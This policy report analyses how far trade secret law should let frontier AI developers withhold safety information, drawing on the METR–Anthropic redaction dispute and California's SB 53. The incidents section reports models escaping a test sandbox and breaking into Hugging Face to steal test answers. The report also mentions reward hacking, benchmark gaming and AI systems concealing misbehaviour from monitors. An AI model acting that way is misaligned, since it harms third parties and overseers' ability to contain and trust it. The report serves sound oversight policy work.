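# Where trade secret protection should end and safety disclosure begin for AI systems

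## What trade secret law protects and why AI developers rely on it

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have many trade secrets, including how they select training data and which experiments failed. Some of this information also bears on whether their models are dangerous, so governments, researchers and customers may have good reason to want it even when the developer has good reason to keep it secret. This report considers which information developers may keep to themselves and who should see the rest.

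A dispute from late 2026 illustrates the problem. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the public its main conclusions. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the missing passages "highly commercially sensitive" and wrote that they could accelerate other AI developers,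 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a case for not publishing material does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence.

White's letter does not mention trade secrets. "Commercially sensitive" is a looser term than the legal concept of a trade secret, and the difference matters in nearly every dispute of this kind.

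### The definition, element by element

United States federal law defines trade secrets in *§1839. Definitions* (2021), a section of title 18 of the U.S. Code that Congress enacted in 1996 and amended in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including methods, procedures and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also derive independent economic value from being neither generally known to other people who could profit from it nor readily discoverable by them through proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to preserve it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*,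 a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, divides the U.S. definition into the same three elements.

Whether information is secret depends on what the people who could use it already know. Until 2016, US federal law judged secrecy by what "the public" knew. Congress then replaced "the public" with another person who could profit from the information, and European law uses the circles that normally deal with such information. So a technique that every large laboratory uses is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives a hypothetical example of information that would qualify, a new rule for filtering datasets that brings a model to some capability more efficiently than publicly known methods. The mere fact that a developer filters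 its data would not qualify, since anyone in the field would assume it.

Trade secret law also does not protect information that a rival could easily work out by lawful means. Once a model is on sale, a competitor can buy access and run a public benchmark on it, so the developer would struggle to claim the score as a secret. Competitors cannot do this with an unreleased model, so its score may still qualify. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argued that the mere fact that a developer has reached a particular capability could be a trade secret.

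Safety information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret most often fails the value requirement. A log of failed training runs meets the requirement, even though it describes nothing that works, because a competitor who read it would save the cost of repeating them. A memo recording that staff skipped a safety test the company had promised to run should fail under the American wording. Publishing the memo might lose the company customers or lead to a lawsuit, but it wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

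European law is a little less clear. One of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would undermine the holder's business or financial interests. A lawyer could try to stretch this definition to cover the memo. But the recital also requires a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential, and it is hard to see what that interest would be here.

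Reasonable measures do not have to provide perfect security. A developer meets the standard for its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, if it keeps them on restricted servers and binds its staff to confidentiality. The weights lose protection once the developer posts them for anyone to download. Test results would probably lose protection too if the developer emailed them to outside experts without a confidentiality agreement. With an agreement, a developer can show evidence to an assessor without giving up its rights.

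The directive's definition of a trade secret excludes the experience and skills that people gain in the normal course of a job. The Ninth Circuit's instruction also separates personal skills from the facts an employee learns, which can be secrets. That boundary can be very hard to find in AI development, where much of the advantage lies in what employees know and can do.

A company that goes to court has to show all this for specific information. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public." The judge accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret.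 But according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with those of competitors, and it lost its request for a preliminary injunction. The company appealed and filed its opening brief on 15 May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Hattingh had expected the difficulty, because summaries seldom let a rival copy something directly, as "nuts and bolts" details do.

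Most trade secret claims are never tested in court. Hattingh pointed out in 2025 that often only a court case settles whether something is a trade secret. Until then, a company has a strong incentive to treat a doubtful item as a trade secret.

### What the right does

Trade secret law protects information only against certain ways of getting and using it. Misappropriation under the American statute means acquiring another's secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or electronic espionage. It also covers disclosing or using the secret without consent, if the person got it improperly or owes a duty to keep it. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful. The European directive also allows independent discovery, and it lets people test or take apart a product they lawfully hold unless a valid contract forbids it. Unlike a patent holder, a trade secret owner cannot stop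 a competitor who independently came up with the same invention.

The extent to which trade secrets are property has long been disputed. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) contrasts the United States, where trade secrets count as intellectual property, with the European Union, which grants no exclusive right in them. American negotiators wanted TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, to describe trade secrets as property, but the drafters settled on a duty to protect "undisclosed information" against dishonest commercial practices.

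Publishing a trade secret ends its protection, even if the person who published it had no right to do so. The owner may still recover damages from that person. But under the directive, once the information is public, courts should not enforce a ban on its use against anyone else who was not responsible for the disclosure. Companies therefore contest disclosure before it happens, because they can win little afterwards.

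Trade secret protection does not excuse a company from a legal duty to disclose. Misappropriation is a wrong against the owner of a secret, so a developer does not commit it by publishing its own information when a statute requires it. The directive leaves intact any rule that obliges companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest, and it makes lawful any disclosure that the law requires or allows. Authorities that receive secrets remain bound by any existing duties of confidentiality.

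Any legal ground a developer has for refusing comes from outside trade secret law. The disclosure statute may contain an exemption, or, in the United States, the company may invoke the constitutional protection of trade secrets as property. (Employees who report suspected lawbreaking have a separate, limited immunity.) Trade secret law would not stop Anthropic from answering Byrne's request by handing over a copy in confidence, and the information would remain a trade secret as long as the committee kept it confidential.

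### Why developers lean on secrecy

Other kinds of intellectual property fit AI badly. Copyright requires a human author, and Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that model weights lack one because a mathematical training process produces them. Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define in an application. Abstract ideas do not qualify, which is a problem for many descriptions of a new algorithm or model architecture. Patent applicants must also explain their inventions publicly.

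Even generous patent rules would not cover most of what puts one AI laboratory ahead of another. Musser attributes progress in AI to better data curation, heavy spending on computing, management techniques and technical know-how. These are mostly small advantages that a departing engineer could describe in a short conversation. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* link the thin protection and the competition for engineers to a turn towards suing rivals and former employees. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI also fear safety evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

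Developers also have reason to fear partial disclosure. Musser describes AI as highly susceptible to reverse engineering. The main example is distillation, in which a third party collects a model's inputs and outputs and uses them to train a smaller model that reproduces its behavior for far less money. Because reverse engineering is lawful, trade secret law may do little against a competitor who does this through ordinary paid access, and the developer has to rely on contract terms and technical barriers. Outsiders can also use a membership inference attack, which involves targeted inputs, to find out whether the training data included a particular item.

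Distillation and membership inference are real threats, but they are a weaker argument against safety disclosure than they seem. Both work through access to the model, which any customer has. Neither becomes much easier when a developer publishes how often its model failed a safety test.

Hattingh's 2025 article describes a harder case, in which a developer invents a very efficient way of testing models and a competitor could reconstruct the whole procedure from its basic premise. Even a one-sentence description would reveal the secret, so the developer might redact the entire procedure. But outsiders who know nothing about how a test works cannot judge how much a good result on it means.

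### Four reasons for withholding

Musser also lists data poisoning as a danger. Someone who knows how a developer collects its data can plant a few manipulated items online and cause models trained on them to behave badly. This is a sound reason to keep collection methods secret, but it concerns security, not competition. Developers and legislators often fail to distinguish it from three other reasons for secrecy.

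| Reason for withholding | Who could exploit the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | A rival that wants a better or cheaper model | A filtering rule that cuts the cost of training |
| Security | A thief or saboteur who targets the developer | The layout of the controls around model weights |
| Danger to the public | Anyone who would use the detail to hurt people | Test transcripts in which a model gives workable steps towards a weapon |
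| Embarrassment or liability | Nobody, though customers, courts and regulators might act on it | A memo recording that staff skipped a promised safety test |

Commercial advantage is the only reason to protect information as a trade secret. Legislators can create separate exemptions for information that would threaten security or endanger the public. The four state bills that Hattingh reviewed in 2025 did this by allowing redactions to protect public safety, national security and cybersecurity, as well as trade secrets.

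Companies' reasons for secrecy justify different amounts of it. The commercial reason for hiding a training method weakens as competitors discover the method themselves, and it is a poor reason to withhold the method from a regulator who will keep it confidential. Instructions for a weapon remain dangerous even after every laboratory has them. Sharing security details, even with someone trustworthy, adds another place they can be stolen from. Avoiding embarrassment does not justify any secrecy about safety, and companies do not offer it as a reason. Hattingh worries that a company with an arguable trade secret claim will use it to withhold information for "other, less valid, reasons".

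Real passages are seldom easy to classify. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's explanation to Byrne is also ambiguous. Information that could accelerate other developers would help Anthropic's competitors, which is a commercial reason to withhold it. It could also speed up the whole field, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called on companies to "pace the frontier", so Anthropic could defend the same redactions as protection for the public. Byrne took the reasoning as a sign that companies put competition ahead of public safety. Outsiders cannot tell which motive weighed more without reading the passages. This may not matter much for this request, since neither motive is an obvious objection to a confidential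 copy, apart from the chance of a leak.

### Secrets in the hands of US agencies

A developer that gives a trade secret to a government has to consider whether the government may disclose it. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905 (a different statute from the Defend Trade Secrets Act), makes it a crime for federal personnel to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information. The Act bans only disclosures "not authorized by law", and Congress has authorized a fair number. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a law firm's note to clients, says that the National Transportation Safety Board may release accident data that contain trade secrets, while the Federal Trade Commission faces limits on disclosing them. A future AI statute could authorize an agency to publish information that section 1905 would otherwise protect.

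Anyone can also request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project has sued under the Act over the federal government's voluntary framework for testing AI models. The administration reached an agreement with the group in September 2026 and then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

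Exemption 4 matters most for records that come from companies. It lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Companies used to have to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that broad promises of transparency by an agency or a company do not destroy the expectation of confidentiality. In that case, a passenger group had sued the Federal Aviation Administration for documents about the return of Boeing's 737 MAX to service, which involved a clear public interest in safety.

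Exemption 4 therefore covers more than trade secret law does. A developer no longer has to show that a competitor would gain anything from the document. The memo about the skipped safety test should not qualify as a trade secret, because it has no value to a rival. But an agency could still refuse to release it if the developer had submitted it under a promise of privacy and a court accepted that it was commercial information.

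## What outsiders need to know about training, evaluations, incidents and security

When an agency withholds the memo about the skipped safety test, the people who lose out are those who would have acted on it. A hospital choosing a model to summarize patient records might have bought a different one, and a regulator might have ordered the company to run the test. Someone who was only curious would have done nothing. The case for disclosing a fact is strongest when it would change someone's decision, and often only the people making that decision need to see it.

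The relevant facts are roughly of four kinds: how a developer trained a model, how the model did in evaluations, what has gone wrong with it, and how well the developer guards it. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In a mature industry, outsiders can often rely on very little information. Elevator riders, for example, need only the inspection certificate. AI has no equivalent yet. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. So for now, someone outside the company needs to see the evidence as well as the company's conclusions, though not every outsider does.

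### Training

Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer used their work, which is mainly a copyright question. For safety, some of the most useful information about training is about the developer's mistakes.

If test questions that a developer meant to keep out of its training data slip in, the model can learn the answers, and its scores on that test no longer mean much. Cotra raises a similar doubt about alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, because outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. To decide how much weight to give a score, an assessor needs to know which tests leaked, how much of the training the leak affected and what the developer did about it. The developer could publish these details, because a rival gains almost nothing from a description of someone else's error.

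Customers need similar information about known flaws. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. A company about to give an AI agent access to its payment system should know how often the model does this and what triggers it. The company doesn't need the scoring rules the developer used in training, which a rival could copy.

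It is harder to decide how much developers should disclose about data sources. An assessor may want to know whether a developer removed papers on engineering viruses from the training data, and how many got through. The public can make do with knowing that the developer filtered the data and how well the assessor thinks the filtering worked. The filtering rule might be a real trade secret, like the one in Hattingh's hypothetical example, and a full list of sources would help someone plant poisoned data. Both should probably go no further than an assessor bound to confidentiality.

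Some laws depend on a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A regulator therefore has to decide whether a given model exceeds this threshold, and outsiders have mostly had to guess.

Outsiders seem to have guessed badly about Anthropic's training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his remark that many models used "considerably less" and mentions a later clarification that the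 figure includes the stages of training after the first.

An outsider's estimate of training compute can easily fall on the wrong side of the legal threshold. The outsider multiplies the number of chips by the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Suppose the outsider assumes 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers, at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second each. If they run for 90 days at 40% of full speed, the total is about 3.1 × 10^26, three times the threshold. If the developer really used 25,000 chips and 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed of each chip, the total is only about 0.8 × 10^26, and the model is not a frontier model under the statute.

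These numbers are close to those in a real revision. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations, or roughly 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After Kaplan's article, Nesov wrote on LessWrong that 25,000 H100s and 16-bit numbers now seemed more likely. Anyone who had used the first estimate to work out which models the law covered would have got it wrong.

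Total spending is easier to find. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a company's compute budget also covers experiments and customers' requests, so the total doesn't show how much it spent on one model.

Kaplan's statement does not exempt Anthropic from the law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single frontier model, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic's largest models did pass the compute threshold. But a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is, so duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover it. The statute also requires the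 department to recommend updates to these definitions. One aim, as quoted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, is to make them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer." Outsiders cannot verify whether a model passes a compute threshold if developers do not disclose how much compute they used.

The user backslashN saw a larger problem for proposed international agreements on AI, many of which would monitor large clusters of chips on the assumption that dangerous models need them. If strong models need less compute than expected, smaller, unmonitored clusters become a concern sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Both were relying on one sentence that Anthropic had chosen to publish, and its statement about "most" Claude models does not settle that question.

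A rival also learns from that sentence that a company can build a strong model with less compute than the rival had supposed. This suggests that better methods exist but doesn't reveal what they are, so the rival gains little. A public yes or no on whether a compute threshold applies to each released model would reveal even less. The regulator would need the operation count and the records behind it, including what the developer counted as an operation, because the same chips perform twice as many operations in the 8-bit format.

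Developers have recently published more than this. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share it. Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide up their compute. Either company could have called its loss curve commercially sensitive, but both published because they saw a use for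 shared figures. A developer's past silence about a number is therefore weak evidence that publishing it would do harm.

### Evaluations

Regulators and assessors often have to decide whether a model has reached a threshold in its developer's safety framework, the company's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks. Published scores may not be enough to decide this. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its tests of biological risk at all. But the analyst could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model o1-preview met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

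In a call for research proposals, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used "evaluation" to mean the complete process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions, tasks and grading. When deciding what to disclose, it helps to separate the result, the method, the test items and elicitation, which is the tester's effort to draw out the model's full ability. Developers like to publish the result, but readers can learn little from it without some of the other information.

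Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded at 17% of a set of hacking tasks, and that its safety framework calls for stronger protections at 20%. If the model solved 10 of 60 tasks, chance could easily have moved the score. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from about 9% to 28%, so the model may be well over the threshold. If the model solved 157 of 898 tasks, the score is still 17%, but the interval narrows to about 15% to 20%.

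The second pair of numbers is real. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, each of which requires a model to turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. Willison (2026) quotes these results in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, from the paper that introduced ExploitGym.

The same results show why the exact version matters. GPT-5.4 solved only 54 tasks, so a report that "GPT-5" was tested could mean a score of 6% or 13%. Readers also can't assume that a newer version is stronger, because Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.6.

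Elicitation can matter more than either. If a model solves a task on one attempt in twenty, a test that allows one attempt will record a failure 95% of the time. An attacker who can make fifty independent attempts with the same model has a chance of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, of succeeding at least once. Safeguards can change a score just as much, since a model that refuses to attempt a task will fail it. OpenAI disabled certain safeguards in its hacking tests so that the results would reflect what the models could do. That is the right setting for judging how dangerous stolen weights would be, but not for judging the product that customers use.

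A score needs to come with at least the number of tasks, the model version, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. These details take up a line or two, and none of them would help a competitor build anything. The readers who need them include customers and independent researchers whom nobody could list in advance, so the details are best made public. Specialists have already worked out what a good report should contain. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions STREAM, a standard for the information companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. At the time, STREAM focused on chemical and biological weapons. METR staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

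Elicitation techniques are more valuable. A developer may have spent months on the instructions and software tools that get the best work out of a model, and a rival could use them in a product. An assessor should see them, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The public needs to know how much effort the developer made and whether the assessor thinks it was enough.

Test items justify the most secrecy, usually for reasons that aren't commercial. Once a developer publishes the questions, later models may train on them, and the test stops working for everyone. Some items also contain dangerous knowledge. A few harmless published examples can show readers what kind of test it is, and an assessor with the full set can check the grading or rerun the test. The answers need even tighter protection, from models as well as people, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

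### Incidents

That month OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

The public learned about the breach in stages. According to Willison, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and attributed it to an AI agent, but did not know which model the attacker had used. On 21 July, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and said that an unreleased, "even more capable" model had also taken part, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, quotes OpenAI calling the incident unprecedented and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saying there had been "no malicious intent."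 OpenAI released a technical report in late August, which Washenko (2026) covered on 26 August in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

Different people could act on each disclosure. After the first, other companies could look for similar intrusions in their own systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could rule out a criminal. After the second, users of GPT-5.6 Sol could ask whether the product might behave in the same way. OpenAI also said that it had isolated the test environment except for a limited route for installing software, and any laboratory with a similar setup could have changed its own that week. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту*, describes several outside specialists blaming human error on the basis of that detail. Dan Guido, founder of the security company Trail of Bits, called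 it a failure of containment with the safety measures switched off.

The August report also described warning signs from before the breach. OpenAI's agents had used internal software in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they caused an outage. If OpenAI had told other developers about the May behavior at the time, they could have checked their own test environments two months before anyone was harmed. The signs are easier to recognize in hindsight. Researchers see odd behavior from models all the time, and a regulator that received every instance would not know which to read. But a short confidential notice to the regulator and other developers is a small burden when agents escape the limits of a test or damage a company's own systems, even if no outsider is harmed. The report also mentions third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used in the attack. Such companies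 need a private warning immediately, whatever the public learns later.

None of this resulted from California's incident-reporting law, SB 53, which did not apply to the incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

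Publishing an incident report helps rivals avoid the same accident, but it may also tell them things that have little to do with safety. OpenAI revealed that it had an unreleased model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which competitors would have wanted to know even if there had been no incident. Outsiders could understand what had happened without the model's name or design, and OpenAI disclosed neither. The technical account of how the models broke in would help an attacker more than a rival.

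Almost all of the explanation for why the models did it comes from OpenAI. The company describes their actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test, and says that safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the behavior as unsafe. Customers deciding whether to keep using those products have reason to care whether the claim about safeguards is true, but they can't check it. An independent investigator with access to the logs and the models could. METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first statement. It covers the questions investigations should answer, the access they might require and how to share the findings. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident on 30 September.

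Cotra wrote on 25 September that, after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. (Reinforcement learning is the stage after pretraining that teaches a model skills such as writing code.) Knowing only that a company slowed down is of little use to other developers. If the company explained that it slowed down because a model reached the internet during training, they could check their own training runs. A regulator deciding whether such a company was right to return to full speed would need to know more, including what the model did with its access and what evidence persuaded the company that the problem was solved. Much of that evidence would probably be about the controls, which makes it a poor candidate for publication.

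### Security

A government deciding whether to trust a developer with a more dangerous model wants to know what kind of attacker the developer could stop. A useful answer might be that the model weights are safe from ordinary criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service. The developer could say this without revealing which servers hold the weights, who has access to them or what software monitors the network, details that would help an intruder.

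Disclosing even a developer's general security level could help a thief identify the weakest laboratory. The risk is greatest while a developer is below the level it promised. It should tell the regulator first and can tell the public once it has closed the gap. A developer that has reached its promised level has less reason to withhold that information, especially if an assessor has confirmed the claim.

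METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) is a good example of how much an organization can safely disclose about security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR gives the dates and consequences, says it considered both incidents near misses, and reports that it then spent more on security. Developers that share confidential material with METR can use these details to decide whether to keep doing so. METR published the update on 31 August, months after the incidents, when the information was of little use to the attackers.

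Software companies have an established practice for timing this kind of publication, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and the two sides agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The finder publishes the details once a fix is available or time runs out, so a slow company cannot delay disclosure indefinitely. If attackers are already using the flaw, users may need a warning sooner, even without a fix.

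OpenAI followed the first part of this practice in July. Its models had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Сизов reports that OpenAI told the supplier and was working with it on a fix. The public learned at once that the flaw existed and that it had mattered. Publishing the details could wait because other users of the software were still exposed.

The practice works less well for weaknesses that a developer finds in its own systems. In ordinary software, the finder is usually separate from the company responsible for the fix, and can press the company to act because the finder has the power to publish. When a developer discovers a flaw in its own defenses, there is no outside finder to publish it if the developer does nothing. An assessor or a regulator could take over that role by recording the flaw, setting a deadline and asking for proof of the repair. Some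 weaknesses may also have no proper fix. If nobody knows how to train away a model's dangerous tendency, a deadline won't produce a solution, but it would still force the developer to tell customers how it is limiting the damage.

Developers also have to guard against the AI systems themselves. METR argued in October 2026 that tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical infrastructure, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. Anything a developer publishes about its monitoring could end up in the training data of a later model. This is a good reason to share the workings of a monitoring system only with assessors, but not a reason to withhold how often it missed something in a test.

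### METR's proposal and its drawbacks

In June 2025, METR set out its own view on developer disclosure in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it called preliminary and below its usual standard for publication. According to an automated digest, PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR argued that current disclosures were not enough to identify potential risks. It wanted developers to share more about their training processes and about what their models, including unreleased ones, can do.

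A report at launch may be soon enough for customers, who have no decision to make about a product they can't buy yet, but it comes too late for a regulator worried about theft or loss of control. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues observe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. The strongest of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

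METR conceded that disclosure could leak competitive information and encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. Companies that must report every alarming result have a reason to run fewer tests.

To address the leaks, METR suggested tiered disclosure, or giving different audiences different amounts of the same information. A developer could share some material only with government bodies or outside researchers, or pass it through a trusted intermediary. This protects fairly well against rivals, provided that the smaller audience keeps the secret. It does much less to reduce the incentive to avoid looking for problems, because a finding that only the regulator sees can still delay a release, and a developer that expects this may prefer not to know. Requiring companies to list the tests they ran, and the obvious ones they did not, would show what they had not checked. Publishing the list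 would also give away little, since it need not reveal how any test works. The incentive would remain for risks so new that nobody knows which tests belong on the list.

METR had asked for less in January 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepted that laboratories need not share everything about their models, because transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It asked them to publish their policies for deciding when to scale up, disclosing dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks of internal use. It also asked for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, who could reveal whether laboratories followed those policies. A policy is safe to publish and gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. But the memo about the skipped safety test records a departure from a published policy, and someone who read only the policy would think the company had run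 the test.

The table lists the main kinds of information and the decisions they support. The third column gives the smallest audience that could make each decision properly.

| Information | Decision | Smallest sufficient audience | What a rival or attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's training compute passed a legal threshold | Which duties apply to the model | The public | A hint about efficiency |
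| The exact count and the records behind it | Whether the developer classified the model correctly | Regulator | A better estimate of efficiency |
| Test material that leaked into training | How far to trust a score | The public | Almost nothing |
| Filtering rules and detailed data sources | Whether dangerous material stayed out of training | Outside assessor | A training method, or a target for poisoning |
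| Score, number of tasks, model version, attempts and safeguards | Whether a model may have reached a risk threshold | The public | Very little |
| Elicitation techniques | Whether the developer tried hard enough | Outside assessor | Better ways to use a model |
| Full test items and answers | Whether the test measures what the developer says | Outside assessor | Answers to train on, and sometimes dangerous knowledge |
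| That an incident happened, which model caused it and who was affected | Whether to keep using the model or check for damage | Affected parties at once, then the public | Possibly the existence of an unreleased model |
| Serious near misses | Whether other laboratories have the same weakness | Regulator and other developers | Some detail about research systems |
| Incident logs and access to the model | Whether the developer's explanation is right | Independent investigator | Attack techniques |
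| Level of protection around model weights | Whether to trust the developer with more dangerous models | The public, or the regulator alone while a gap remains | An idea of which developer to attack |
| Layout of controls and unfixed flaws | What to repair, and by when | Those who can fix them, and an assessor or regulator to set the deadline | A way in |

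## How AI laws let developers redact

American law has only partly adopted METR's idea of tiered disclosure. California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to publish certain documents, but let them redact the sensitive parts. For the most part, these laws give state officials no express right to read the redacted parts.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for the other two. Its author had seen Governor Gavin Newsom veto a stricter bill in 2024, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the new approach "very light-touch." *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach, in which companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The redaction rules affect how much evidence those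 bodies can check.

### What California requires

SB 53's heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers. The enacted text, in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines these as frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous and the security of unreleased model weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

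Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law does not cover risks such as a model garbling a hospital's patient records.

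Before publishing, the developer may make redactions "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It may not redact information merely because it is embarrassing. The Act doesn't define trade secrets, so a court would presumably use the definition in existing law.

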